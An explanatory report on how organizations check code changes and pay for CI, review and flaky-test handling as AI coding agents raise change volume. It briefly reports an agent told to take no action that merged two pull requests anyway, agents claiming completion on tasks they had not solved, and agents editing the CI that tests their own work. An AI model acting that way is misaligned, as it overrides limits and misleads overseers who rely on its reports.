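# Economic pressure on verification budgets as AI coding agents scale

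## How a code change is checked before it ships

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and proposes changes to a program over many steps with little supervision. Whether a change comes from an agent or a person, the organization behind the software usually tests it, scans it for known kinds of mistakes and asks someone to review it before it reaches users. These checks are forms of verification, which is any activity that produces evidence about whether a code change does what it should and nothing harmful. An organization's verification budget is the amount of money, computing power, waiting time and human attention it uses on verification in a given period.

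Most processes for checking software developed around the speed at which people write it. Agents have removed that limit in some places. At Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, the number of changes merged into the main codebase each day rose more than tenfold between May and September 2026, and the company now counts building and testing among its bottlenecks (Anthropic, 2026).

A small example shows what the checks involve. Suppose an online shop promises free shipping on orders of 50 dollars or more, but customers whose orders come to exactly 50 dollars complain that they had to pay for it. The checkout code checks whether the total is greater than 50 instead of at least 50, and the fix takes one character. However, a second program, which prints the invoices, has its own copy of the rule with the same mistake, and it sits in a different repository (a project's store of code and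 its history). If a programmer fixes only the checkout code, these customers will see free shipping on the screen and a shipping charge on the invoice.

### The agent's own trial runs

An engineer passes the complaint to an agent, which works in a sandbox, an isolated, disposable environment where its code can run without reaching other systems. The code-hosting company GitHub sells one such agent. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a temporary environment in which the agent explores the code, edits it and runs tests and linters (programs that flag suspicious or untidy code). Each session lasts at most 59 minutes. GitHub also restricts the agent's internet access and lets it write only to a single branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared code untouched. Anthropic's developers use remote machines that can send data only to approved destinations. In *How Anthropic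 secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, the company's deputy security chief, Clinton, explains that if an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in text it reads, this restriction leaves it few places to send stolen data.

The agent finds the comparison, corrects it, writes a test that places an order of exactly 50 dollars, and runs the test. A passing test shows that the code runs and behaves as the agent expected in the cases it thought of. But the agent wrote both the change and the test, so a misreading of the task will affect both.

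An agent's report that it has finished is even weaker evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports results for four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. The tests that agents write for themselves can also miss errors. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a synthesis of research on agent-written software, describes a study by Chen and colleagues of agents working on a standard set of programming problems. Many of the agents' tests mainly displayed values and had few assertions that would fail if a value were wrong. The agents also wrote tests about as often on the problems they failed as on the ones they solved.

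In the shop's case, the agent did its job properly but still missed something because it couldn't see the invoice program. By default, GitHub's agent can see only the repository it is working in. The cost of this stage is mostly compute, since GitHub charges for machine time and use of the model.

### Automated checks on the pull request

The agent now opens a pull request (PR), which proposes a code change for checks and review. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), the project's maintainers then review the PR and either merge it, adding the change to the shared code, or close it.

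Submitting the PR normally starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of every submitted change on shared machines. The build checks that the pieces fit together into a working program. The tests then run parts of that program and compare the results with the expected ones. A check that must pass before a change can merge is called a merge gate, and CI is the most common one. CI repeats some of what the agent already did in the sandbox, but this is useful because the machine is clean, other people wrote most of the tests, and CI records the result with the exact version of the code that produced it.

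*VeeReview* (2026) pairs a change to one module's logic with unit tests, which exercise that module alone, and a change to an interface with integration tests, which exercise several parts together. It also cautions that a pull request with no test evidence may have been verified elsewhere. The shop's repair looks like a change to one module's logic, and it comes with a suitable unit test. But only a test that ran the checkout and the invoice program together would expose the remaining fault, and nobody has written one.

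A green result from CI means that the tests that exist and were run have passed. In large codebases, the full set is often too slow to run on every change, according to Jarmak. Some tests are also flaky, meaning they can pass or fail on the same code. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a study of Bashi AI, a London startup that builds its product largely with agents, describes a test that passed in CI and then failed in three of five runs on a reviewer's own machine. Tests can also be wrong. According to Bhati, OpenAI examined 138 benchmark tasks that one of the strongest models could not reliably solve and found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. This shows that specialists can write tests that give the wrong result. The figure is weak evidence of how common bad tests are in general, because OpenAI picked the tasks most likely to have problems and a benchmark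 differs from a company's test suite.

A change that edits the CI configuration itself is especially hard to check. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) calls the problem circular: if an agent alters the pipeline that tests its work, and the PR merges without a formal review, a passing result is only weak evidence that the change works.

CI also runs code that nobody may have read yet, so by default GitHub doesn't run CI on its agent's pull requests until a person with write access has reviewed the code and clicked a button. Administrators can remove this step, but GitHub warns that this may give unreviewed code access to a project's secrets, such as passwords and keys. CI is meant to be automatic, but it can therefore take up people's attention as well as machine time, and everyone who needs the result has to wait.

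Alongside the tests, scanners examine the code without executing it, which is called static analysis. They check the work of GitHub's agent for insecure code, newly added outside components with known vulnerabilities, and passwords left in the text. Static scanners are good at finding faults that someone has already described, but they can't determine whether shipping should be free at exactly 50 dollars. Dynamic scans, which probe a running copy of the system, can find some logic faults that static scans can't. Clinton notes that both kinds usually cost more as the volume of code grows, so each team has to decide how much coverage it wants.

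### Review and merge

A reviewer then reads the diff, which shows the lines that changed, and comments, objects or approves. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes review as a way to find problems before they ship and to spread an understanding of the code through the team. Tests can do much of the work of finding problems, but they do very little to spread that understanding.

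Short diffs are easy to misjudge. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but would have broken the service's login system. An AI reviewer, a model that comments on or approves code changes, flagged it before the merge. The shop's one-character repair could easily be approved just as quickly, and its diff is correct in itself. A reviewer will catch the problem only by remembering that the shop also has invoices. The two engineers Manji surveyed said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values, and added little when it confirmed what CI had already shown. Two people on one team are a small sample, but their account fits the fact that a fault in how two programs work together does not appear in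 the code of either.

Code review takes the reviewer's attention and keeps the author waiting. An AI reviewer shifts much of that burden back to compute, though it also takes time (about 20 minutes on average for Anthropic's version). Teams can configure how far a model may stand in for a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an AI reviewer's approval can count toward the number a project requires, but only if an administrator turns the feature on. On the Claude Code team, an automatic classifier decides whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvals, and changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

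Approvals and check results can be out of date by the time a change merges. The author may push another edit after the approval, or a colleague's change may merge first and conflict with this one. For a merge to be sound, Manji requires that someone other than the author approved the change and that the required check passed, both before the merge and on the exact version that merged. A merge queue deals with the colleague's change by running the checks again on the latest shared code with the new change added, which takes more compute and some more waiting.

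### Release and monitoring

Merged code can be released in stages. Wang says a new Claude Code feature usually sits behind a flag, a switch that engineers can turn off quickly, and goes first to Anthropic's own employees, then to users who have chosen to get the newest version, and later to everyone else. Meanwhile, the change's author and an on-call engineer watch for problems, ready to fix the change or roll it back.

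This stage yields evidence that no earlier one can, because real people are now using the software with real data. It is poor at finding faults that are rare or silent. The shop's employees may never place an order of exactly 50 dollars. Nothing crashes, so no alarm goes off, and the first sign of trouble is a customer asking about a shipping charge. A fault like this, which passes all checks and reaches users, is called an escaped defect. Rolling back the code takes minutes, but it doesn't correct the invoices already sent. The verification that nobody did earlier has fallen partly to customers, and the remaining work falls to support staff and engineers.

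*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) traced later repairs back to merged pull requests and found that agents' changes needed repair more often than people's. At the time of merging, measures taken from a pull request's history did little to distinguish the changes that would later need repair. The code itself may offer better clues, but Clinton estimates that Anthropic's current automated code checks would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

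Checks that share a blind spot catch far fewer faults together than independent checks would. If four independent checks each missed one fault in five, only 16 faults in 10,000 would get past all of them. But the invoice fault got past the sandbox, CI and review, all because everybody was looking at the checkout. Adding another check with the same blind spot helps little.

### Verification and oversight

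Oversight, as used here, is people's practical ability to know what agents put into software and to stop or reverse it. Verification produces evidence about the code. More verification often brings more oversight, because a reviewer who reads a change to look for faults also learns something about it. But a team could run every check above and still have nobody who knows what went into the software.

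A change can be well tested without any person having read it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of that product's code and that, by the team's own account, nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. At Bashi AI, the startup in Manji's study, all 263 merges into the main code over two weeks met the strict condition above, excluding automatic updates of outside components. For 71 of them, however, the only valid approval came from an agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead. Those 71 changes had passed their tests, so they were reasonably well verified. But Manji had made some of the approval decisions personally, left others to the agents, and kept no record of which were which, so it is now impossible to establish whether a person decided to accept any particular change.

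A change can also be well understood but poorly tested. An engineer may read a database change carefully, understand every line and approve it, even though no one has run it on a realistic copy of the data. There is then little evidence that the change works.

Wang argues that asking whether a human read the code is an imprecise way of asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. This seems right for finding faults, since readers easily miss a bad line. It is less conclusive for oversight, where the organization also wants people to know what the code does. Logs, spot checks and a quick way to undo changes also help people stay in control of code they have not read. Written instructions help less. At Bashi AI, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests anyway, and the team found out from a routine query.

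### Where checking stops

The shop can't test every possible input. A function that takes two ordinary 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about $10^{22}$ years. A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, but it only shows that the program matches a written specification. Few ordinary programs have a complete specification, and the person who writes it can forget the invoices as easily as the programmer did. No finite set of checks proves ordinary software correct, so every organization has to choose when to stop checking.

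As a rough rule, one more check on a change is worth running when $p \times d \times L > c$, where $p$ is the chance that the change still contains a fault, $d$ is the chance that the check would find it, $L$ is the loss if it escapes, and $c$ is the cost of the check. If one change in a hundred has a fault, the check finds half of the faults, and an escape costs 1,000 dollars, the check is worth up to 5 dollars per change. It is worth much less for a spelling correction in a help page and may be worth far more for a change to the payment system. Nobody knows $p$ or $d$ very precisely, and $L$ depends on whose losses the organization counts. Bhati proposes a fuller version, in which an organization weighs the value of a change against its cost in money, the expected loss from failure, and the human attention it takes up. Bhati treats the weights as policy choices with no universal values.

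The rough rule doesn't include the cost of writing the change, so cheaper code alone is no reason to check each change less. But the costs of checking recur with every change, so an organization that merges ten times as many changes on the same verification budget has a tenth as much to spend on each. It can buy more machine time within the hour, but it can't add experienced reviewers that quickly. It can enlarge the budget, find cheaper ways to get the same evidence, or accept less evidence per change. The question is how cheaper changes affect the point at which checking stops, and whether people's control over the software changes too.

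## What automated checks cost to run

The rough rule for when one more check is worth running used $c$ for the cost of that check. For an automated check, this cost has five parts: machine time, set-up before the tests can start, storage for the files a run leaves behind, waiting, and upkeep of the pipeline. Only the first three appear on an invoice, but waiting and upkeep can easily cost more than the other three combined.

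### Machine time

CI services usually charge by the CI minute, which is one minute of one machine's time running a job. A job is a series of steps that runs on a single machine, and one CI run may consist of many jobs. On GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, the machine time for a run costs

$$C = \sum_j \lceil t_j \rceil \times r_j$$

where $t_j$ is the length of job $j$ in minutes, the brackets round it up to a whole minute, and $r_j$ is the rate for the machine. If the jobs are all alike, this is the number of jobs times the minutes per job times the rate. GitHub's *Actions runner pricing* lists a Linux machine with two processor cores at 0.6 cents a minute. A run of ten 12-minute jobs therefore uses 120 CI minutes and costs 72 cents.

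Other machines cost more. The table compares current rates with those in a copy of GitHub's price list from before a cut in January 2026. The last column assumes the jobs take 12 minutes on every machine, although machines with more cores would often finish sooner.

| Machine | Old rate (cents per minute) | Current rate (cents per minute) | Ten 12-minute jobs now (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2 cores | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
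| Windows, 2 cores | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| Linux, 8 cores | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.64 |
| macOS, 3 or 4 cores | 8.0 | 6.2 | 7.44 |
| Linux, 96 cores | 38.4 | 25.2 | 30.24 |

The number of jobs can grow quickly when a project supports several systems. *Environmental Impact of CI/CD Pipelines* (Saavedra, Mendes and Ferreira, 2025) shows a simplified configuration for Flacoco, a tool that locates faults in Java programs. The configuration combines two versions of Java, five compiler versions and three operating systems, so every push starts 30 jobs. If each job took 12 minutes in a private repository, a push would cost $9.36, with the ten macOS jobs making up about four-fifths of the total.

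Rounding matters most for short jobs, since a job of eight seconds costs as much as one of a full minute. playpark's *GitHub Actionsの無料枠が月の途中で尽きる* (2026), a Japanese web company's analysis of CI use, gives an example from an organization on GitHub's free plan. One job took a little over ten seconds to work out which packages a change affected, so that CI could run only the tests it needed. In the first 13 days of October, the job ran 164 times for a total of 36 minutes, but GitHub counted 179 minutes, or 9% of the month's free allowance.

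Those 179 minutes would cost about a dollar at the Linux rate. But the organization had already used 1,893 of its 2,000 free minutes with 18 days left in the month, and GitHub blocks further use at the limit if an account has no payment method. A small team can therefore run out of minutes abruptly, even when the extra minutes it needs would cost very little.

GitHub includes 3,000 minutes a month in its Team plan and 50,000 in its Enterprise plan, and standard machines are free for public repositories. Unwin (2026), in *GitHub Actions pricing in 2026*, explains that the allowance for private repositories is a dollar amount that each job uses up at its machine's rate. (Unwin writes for runners.io, which sells CI machines in competition with GitHub.) The Team plan's allowance is 18 dollars, which covers 3,000 minutes on two-core Linux but only about 290 on macOS, and can't be used on the larger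 machines.

### Set-up and storage

Before a job can test anything, it has to download the project's code and install the outside components it needs. In the runs that Saavedra and colleagues examined, the standard step for fetching the code alone took 12.2% of all execution time. Each job usually starts on a clean machine, so it has to repeat this setup.

A cache avoids some of the repetition by keeping components that rarely change. depmedicdev-byte's *What 20 popular open-source projects pay for GitHub Actions*, an anonymous blog post, estimates that a job usually takes one to three minutes longer without a cache. That would add 6 to 18 cents to the 72-cent run. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that caching saves a sizeable amount for very little money, since GitHub stores up to 10 gigabytes of cache per repository for free and charges 7 cents per gigabyte a month beyond that.

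Even so, *The Promise and Reality of Continuous Integration Caching* (2026), which analyzed 513,384 builds, found that only 30% of 1,279 projects on Travis CI, an older service, had adopted caching. Projects with more dependencies and more commits tended to adopt it earlier. This makes sense because a small project within its free allowance saves no money by caching and still has to maintain the configuration.

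Jobs also leave behind files, such as finished programs and test reports, which GitHub calls artifacts. Storing them costs 25 cents per gigabyte a month above the plan's allowance, and GitHub keeps them for 90 days by default. If a team makes 100 runs a day and each leaves 200 megabytes, after 90 days it is storing about 1,800 gigabytes, which costs 450 dollars a month. At 72 cents a run, the machine time costs 2,160 dollars a month. Keeping the files for only a week would reduce the storage bill to about 35 dollars a month, but engineers investigating a fault that took a month to surface could no longer inspect the older files.

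### Waiting

The ten jobs cost 72 cents whether they run side by side and finish in 12 minutes or run one after another and take two hours. But GitHub limits how many jobs an account can run at once, depending on its plan, and queues the rest.

Splitting the tests among more jobs shortens the wait but costs more. Suppose a run has ten 12-minute jobs, each spending one minute on set-up and 11 on tests. If the team splits the same tests among 100 jobs, each takes just over two minutes, and GitHub rounds that up to three for billing. The run then costs $1.80 instead of $0.72, and the result arrives about ten minutes sooner.

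Whether that is a good trade depends on what the author does while waiting. A developer who costs 60 dollars an hour costs a dollar a minute, about 170 times as much as the two-core machine, so the extra 1.08 dollars is worth paying if the longer wait would waste more than about one minute of the developer's work. A developer who switches to another task may lose much less than the full ten minutes, though switching back takes some effort. There is no wage cost while an agent waits, but a 12-minute test suite can run at most four times in one of GitHub's 59-minute agent sessions.

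Developers described this trade-off well before agents were common. For *Trade-Offs in Continuous Integration* (2017), Hilton, Nelson and colleagues interviewed 16 developers and surveyed more than 500 others. One of the main tensions they identified was between speed and certainty, since running more tests gives developers more confidence in a change but delays the results. The evidence is self-reported, so it shows that developers feel the burden of waiting but doesn't put a dollar figure on it.

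### Upkeep

CI configuration is a program that someone has to write, repair and update. Onsori Delicheh, Cardoen and colleagues surveyed 419 practitioners for *Automation and Reuse Practices in GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) and report that developers often see this maintenance as a burden. Several respondents complained that workflows, the files that tell GitHub which jobs to run, are hard to test and debug.

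Teams often put off maintaining their workflows. Workflows rely on shared components that other people publish, and most use releases at least seven months out of date, according to earlier research summarized in *Beyond the YAML File* (2026). *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that many workflows set no time limit for their jobs. By default, GitHub lets a hung job run for six hours, which costs $2.16 on two-core Linux and more than $22 on macOS and produces no evidence about the code.

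The same analysis found that 42.1% of workflows built the software without running any tests. Some of these projects may test in a separate workflow or on another service. In the others, a passing result means only that the program compiles.

Maintenance doesn't seem to be the main reason projects don't use continuous integration (CI). In *Usage, Costs, and Benefits of Continuous Integration in Open-Source Projects*, Hilton, Tunnell and colleagues (2016) studied 34,544 projects and surveyed 442 developers. Developers whose projects had no CI most often cited unfamiliarity with it or a lack of automated tests, and fewer cited maintenance costs. The survey is ten years old and covers open-source projects, where nobody has to account for the hours.

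### What projects pay and what they get

*Resource Usage and Optimization Opportunities in Workflows of GitHub Actions* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2024) estimates that running workflows costs $504 a year for an average repository on a paid plan. The dataset covers 1.3 million runs with 3.7 million jobs, from about 950 repositories. Building and testing used 91.2% of the resources, so trimming anything else would save little. Pull requests triggered about half of the usage, pushes to a branch 30.9%, and scheduled runs 15.5%.

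The 2024 average of 504 dollars a year is small next to the cost of a programmer's time, since one hour a month of pipeline upkeep at 60 dollars an hour would cost 720 dollars a year. But the average describes repositories with modest traffic, so it is a poor guide to the bill of a company whose agents submit changes around the clock. At the old rate of 0.8 cents a minute, 504 dollars would have paid for about 525 runs of ten 12-minute jobs, or fewer than two a day. A repository with 100 such runs a day would pay about 26,000 dollars a year even at today's lower rate.

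*Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice* (Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2017) provides evidence on the return from this spending. It examined test failures in 61 Java projects that used Travis CI and inferred the cause of each failure from how developers had resolved it. Of the test runs, 18% failed, and flaky tests caused 13% of those failures. Of the remaining failures, 74% revealed a bug in the software, and in 26% the test itself was wrong or out of date.

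Together, these figures mean that about 12 of every 100 runs failed because of a real bug. If each run cost 72 cents, each failure that exposed a bug would take roughly 6 dollars of machine time. This estimate combines old data on Java projects with a made-up run, so only the order of magnitude means much, and one bug can cause several failed runs. Still, 6 dollars is far less than the cost of most escaped defects, so these numbers give a typical project little reason to stop running its tests to save on machines.

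The case for trimming is stronger for individual jobs. An average of 6 dollars per bug could come from a few jobs that catch nearly everything and many that catch almost nothing. If only one in 10,000 runs of the tenth job finds a bug that the other nine miss, each of those bugs costs 720 dollars to find. To cut its bill sensibly, an organization needs to know how many bugs each job catches, which the invoice doesn't show.

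### Runs that tell nobody anything

Some runs yield almost no useful evidence. When an author pushes a new version while CI is still testing the previous one, the old run continues unless the team has set GitHub to cancel it. An anonymous survey of 20 projects by depmedicdev-byte found this setting missing for 13% of the jobs it priced. It estimates that cancellation can reduce eight full runs to one on a pull request with eight pushes. That is a best case, because GitHub still charges for the minutes used before cancellation, and there is no saving if each run finishes before the next push.

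Repeating a run on the same code can be wasteful too. In the organization that playpark describes, CI tested changes again after they had merged, and this was one of the main uses of its free allowance. But if another change merged in the meantime, the second run tests a combination that nobody has tested before, so a team has to check that the code is identical before removing the repeat run.

Scheduled runs are the largest category. Saavedra and colleagues randomly sampled about 20,000 public GitHub repositories that used Actions in 2024 and obtained records of 2.2 million runs from 18,683 of them. Scheduled runs took up 33.9% of the execution time, more than twice the share that Bouzenia and Pradel had found, probably because a random sample includes many forgotten projects. Forks, which are copies of other people's repositories, accounted for 37.7% of all execution time, and scheduled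 runs made up most of that. One fork of the encryption library OpenSSL used 626 hours of machine time on scheduled runs in 2024 before GitHub's inactivity rule stopped them.

GitHub turns scheduled runs off by default on forks of public repositories and disables them after 60 days without activity. Both groups of researchers want stricter rules, and Bouzenia and Pradel estimate that simple changes of this kind would cut execution time by 1.1% to 31.6% in the affected workflows. Some scheduled runs are useful, though, because a nightly test of an active project can reveal that an update to an outside component has broken it. Clearly inactive repositories used about 10.9% of the scheduled time in the 2024 sample, which is under 4% of overall execution time.

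The owners of those forks had little reason to notice, because standard machines are free for public repositories. The runs still use energy and water. To estimate their environmental impact, Saavedra and colleagues repeated one run from each of 1,463 repositories and measured its processor, memory and network use. They applied the averages to the recorded run times and scaled the result to an estimated 11 million public repositories that use Actions. Their most likely figures for 2024 are 457 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 5,738 kiloliters of water, including a share of the emissions and water from making the hardware.

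The true amounts could be quite different because GitHub doesn't disclose where its machines are, and the carbon estimate ranges from 151 to 995 tonnes depending on the region. The researchers could repeat only successful runs that needed no passwords or keys, which probably favors simple projects. The estimate also excludes private repositories, where companies do much of their testing. Even so, the central estimate works out at about 41 grams of carbon dioxide a year per repository. The environmental impact is a good reason to switch off abandoned schedules, but at this level it gives a project almost no reason to test its changes less.

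### GitHub changes its prices

Organizations can avoid GitHub's machine rates by running jobs on their own computers, which GitHub calls self-hosted runners. GitHub still provides the software that assigns jobs to these machines, and for years it did so for free. On December 16, 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that it would charge 0.2 cents a minute for self-hosted jobs in private repositories from March 2026, and that its rates for hosted machines would fall by up to 39% on January 1, 2026.

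Under the same plan, GitHub cut its hosted rates by roughly 40% and added a flat 0.2-cent charge to every minute, on its own machines and on customers' machines. Cheaper hosted machines therefore generally had a smaller net reduction. The two-core Linux rate fell by 25%, which lowered the price of the run of ten 12-minute jobs from 96 cents to 72. On a customer's own machines, GitHub's charge for the same run would have risen from nothing to 24 cents, in addition to the customer's hardware and electricity costs. The new charge equaled the full per-minute price of renting GitHub's smallest Linux machine.

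GitHub argued that customers who rented its machines had been subsidizing those who brought their own. It calculated that 96% of customers would see no change in their bills. Of the other 4%, most would pay less and 15% would pay more, by a median of about $13. These figures count customers, though, and a few very large customers may use a large share of the minutes. A company doing 200 of the example runs each working day on its own machines would have owed more than $1,000 a month.

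Developers objected strongly, and GitHub had postponed the charge by December 18, according to Techzine's *GitHub bends to criticism and delays paid self-hosting of runners*. GitHub conceded it should have involved users more in the planning, but maintained that running the service had real costs. The cut in hosted rates went ahead on January 1.

The charge was still on hold when Unwin updated his account of the prices on November 18, 2026, and the hosted rates had not changed again. For now, GitHub does not charge customers for using their own machines, but the machines take work to run. In the standard set-up, each runner handles only one job at a time, so songmu (2026), in *GitHub Actions Self-hosted runnerをお手軽にスケールさせる ghalet*, describes writing a program to start more runners on demand. songmu also warns that the service is not guaranteed to stay free.

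Since June 1, 2026, each review by GitHub's AI reviewer in a private repository has used Actions minutes and incurred a separate charge for the model. A team that turns on AI review therefore has fewer free minutes left for its tests.

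## Flaky tests and the price of false alarms

When a CI run fails, someone has to find out why, and often nothing is wrong with the change. Many of these false alarms come from flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. A false alarm wastes little machine time but a lot of attention.

### Why the same code passes and then fails

A test's result can change when something it depends on changes, and timing often does. A test may start a background task and check the result before the task has finished, which happens more often on a busy machine. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Uber that calculated a cutoff time, rounded down to the second. The program calculated the same cutoff a moment later, so the test could fail if the clock reached the next second in between.

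Tests can also interfere with each other through shared state. Several tests at Uber set the same environment variable to different values, and when they ran in parallel, one could read another's value. When tests run one after another, their order can matter, because a test that creates a folder and doesn't delete it may cause a later test to fail.

Some tests use random inputs and fail when an input happens to be invalid. Others expect the items in a collection to come back in a particular order, which many languages and databases don't guarantee, so they fail some of the time. Tests that contact another machine also fail when the network fails.

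Of the 197 repairs to flaky tests that Uber's developers accepted, 37% dealt with unpredictable scheduling of tasks and 33% with unordered collections. The code studied was in Go, which makes heavy use of parallel tasks, so the mix may differ elsewhere.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a project has $N$ tests, each test fails falsely with probability $f$, and these failures are independent. A change with no faults then passes with probability

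$$(1-f)^N$$

With 1,100 tests and $f$ = 0.01%, this comes to 89.6%. About one run of the full suite in ten fails because of a false alarm, even though each test gives a false alarm only once in 10,000 runs. With 2,200 tests, it would be about one in five. A growing test suite therefore produces more false alarms even if the new tests are as reliable as the old ones.

The usual remedy is to rerun a failed test and ignore the failure if the test then passes. With up to $r$ reruns, a test blocks a clean change only if it fails $r+1$ times in a row, so the change passes with probability $(1-f^{r+1})^N$. In the example, one rerun reduces false failures from one run in ten to about one in 90,000.

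Real test suites improve less than this because a few tests cause many of the false failures. Leinen, Elsner and colleagues (2024), in *Cost of Flaky Tests in Continuous Integration*, examined six months of test logs from CQSE, a software company in Munich. Of 1,092 user interface tests, 735 never failed falsely. The other 357 had a median false-failure rate of 0.02%, but the worst failed falsely in 10.44% of its runs. From these rates, the researchers calculated that 66.63% of CI runs would fail falsely without reruns, 3.41% with one rerun, 0.21% with two and 0.02% with three. The worst test alone would fail twice in a row in about 1.1% of runs, nearly a third of the 3.41%.

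This calculation assumes that tests fail independently, but in the logs they appear not to. Without reruns, 51.88% of runs would have failed, fewer than the calculated 66.63%. Clustering of false failures in the same runs would explain the gap, because it would leave more runs with none.

Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, found the same bunching in open-source code. They used records of 10,000 test runs for each of 24 Java projects and grouped flaky tests that tended to fail in the same runs. Of 810 flaky tests, 606 (75%) belonged to one of 45 clusters, which averaged 13.5 tests each. In one project, two login tests failed in the same 8 runs out of 10,000, both with a refused connection as the underlying error. Network problems contributed to 25 clusters, and unreliable outside services or components to 14. But only 10 of the 22 projects with flaky tests had any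 clusters, and three large projects accounted for about two-thirds of the clustered tests.

If the 1,100 tests in the example always failed in clusters of 13 or 14, there would be only about 81 independent sources of false failure, and fewer than 1% of runs would produce a false alarm. But an immediate rerun would be less likely to help, because the shared cause, such as a server that is down, may still be present. Repairs would be more effective, since fixing one shared cause can stop a dozen tests from failing.

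### What reruns hide

Reruns reliably separate false alarms from real faults only if real faults make a test fail every time, and some don't. Suppose a change makes one payment in five fail. A test that makes one payment has a 20% chance of catching the fault without reruns, 4% with one rerun, and less than 0.01% with five. For any intermittent fault, reruns reduce the chance of finding it, which is $d$ in the rough rule for whether a check is worth its cost.

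Fixing a flaky test fairly often means changing the product. Of 197 repairs that CQSE made to deal with flaky tests, 75% changed only the test, 9% changed only the product and 16% changed both. Not all of the product changes will have fixed something users would notice, but a team that treats every flaky test as a bad test will miss some real faults.

*A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (Habchi, Haben and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 14 practitioners and describes this mistake, in which developers attribute real intermittent bugs to flaky tests. It also warns that developers who lose trust in their tests may ignore failures and merge broken code. When CQSE's staff labeled the causes of failed runs on the company's main and release branches, flaky tests accounted for 206 and real test failures for 83, so a developer who dismissed every test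 failure would have been right about 70% of the time.

Leinen and colleagues defend reruns by arguing that the change being tested usually didn't cause the flaky failure. They also point out that the same tests run so often that an intermittent fault will show up sooner or later. This is a good argument if someone reads the logs, but reruns give little protection against a fault that the change has just introduced, because the change may reach users before a pattern appears.

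### What false alarms cost one company

CQSE's product has about a million lines of code and roughly 30 developers. Leinen and colleagues, three of whom work there, estimated what flaky tests cost the company by combining five years of repair records with six months of test logs and the hours developers booked. Their model has one equation for each of six kinds of cost and one for the total.

| Cost | How the model calculates it | CQSE's monthly cost |
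|---|---|---|
| Automatic reruns | Number of reruns × cost of running one test | $3 |
| Investigation | Hours × hourly rate, plus jobs restarted by hand × cost per job | $2,558 |
| Repair | Hours × hourly rate | $2,250 |
| Delay | Extra development hours × hourly rate, plus losses to the organization | $0 |
| Management | Hours spent on tools for tracking flaky tests × hourly rate | $360 |
| Escaped bugs | Number of bugs × average cost of each | $0 |
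| Total | Sum of the six costs | $5,171 |

The researchers couldn't disclose what CQSE pays its developers, so they assumed $150 an hour. Investigating a failed run took 2 minutes and 16 seconds on average, which comes to $5.67. Rerunning one test took about 19 seconds on a machine that cost 4.4 cents an hour, which comes to 0.02 cents, so one investigation costs as much as about 24,000 reruns. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives the cost of a rerun as $0.02. At that price, the 11,063 monthly reruns would have cost about $221 instead of $3. Even at GitHub's rate of 0.6 cents a minute, a rerun would cost only a fifth of a cent.

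Developers also restarted whole jobs by hand to see whether a failure would go away. These restarts used 2.81% of the machine time for the interface tests, more than four times as much as the automatic reruns.

The paper's main result is that flaky tests took up at least 2.5% of developers' time: 1.1% for investigation, 1.3% for repairs and 0.1% for the tracking tool. These figures are rough. The repair share comes from 2021, the year with the highest share, and using the five-year average of 1.04% would lower the total to about 2.3%. The investigation share counts every run in which an interface test failed, although about a third of such failures in the labeled sample were real. But developers thought the estimate of 2 minutes and 16 seconds per investigation was, if anything, too low, and it leaves out the time they needed to return to their previous work. The zeros for delay and escaped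 bugs reflect the developers' opinion that both were negligible, and nobody measured either.

In March 2023, CQSE raised the maximum number of automatic reruns from one to five. Its staff now review the worst tests once a week instead of investigating each flaky failure. Over the next five months, 449 of 9,417 CI runs (4.8%) had a flaky test that needed more than one rerun to pass. Avoiding those investigations, at $5.67 each, saved about $500 a month. Developers found no increase in undetected bugs, but five months is a short time in which to notice intermittent faults.

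### Four ways to respond

Leinen and colleagues compare four policies in simplified form. Most organizations combine them.

| Policy | What happens | Main costs | Where it is used or fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rerun | CI reruns a failed test many times and reports only persistent failures | Machine time, and intermittent faults that escape | Google and SAP |
| Immediate fix | Developers investigate and repair a flaky test when it first appears | Developers' time | Microsoft, in a moderate form |
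| Quarantine | CI ignores the results of known flaky tests | Faults that only those tests would catch | Google |
| Case-by-case investigation | Each developer decides whether a failure matters | Developers' time, and wrong guesses | Small or young projects |

At CQSE, how quickly repairing a flaky test pays for itself depends on how often the test raises false alarms. The company has about 2,000 CI runs a month, and a repair that changes only the test takes a median of 68 minutes, which costs 170 dollars. Without reruns, a test with the median false-failure rate of 0.02% raises a false alarm less than once every two months, so repairing it would take about six years to pay off. The worst test would raise about 209 false alarms a month, and repairing it would pay off within a week. With one automatic rerun, it would still cause about 22 failed runs a month, and the repair would pay off in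 about six weeks. Fixing every flaky test immediately is therefore wasteful if the fault is only in the test, but leaving the worst few unrepaired wastes more.

Quarantine seems the riskiest of the four. A test that fails falsely 1% of the time will still fail on every run if the feature it checks is completely broken, and a team that ignores the test will miss that warning. Leinen and colleagues cite Rahman and Rigby's finding that Firefox builds with failing flaky tests received more crash reports than the average build. That doesn't prove the ignored tests had detected the crashes, but it is a good reason to keep quarantines short.

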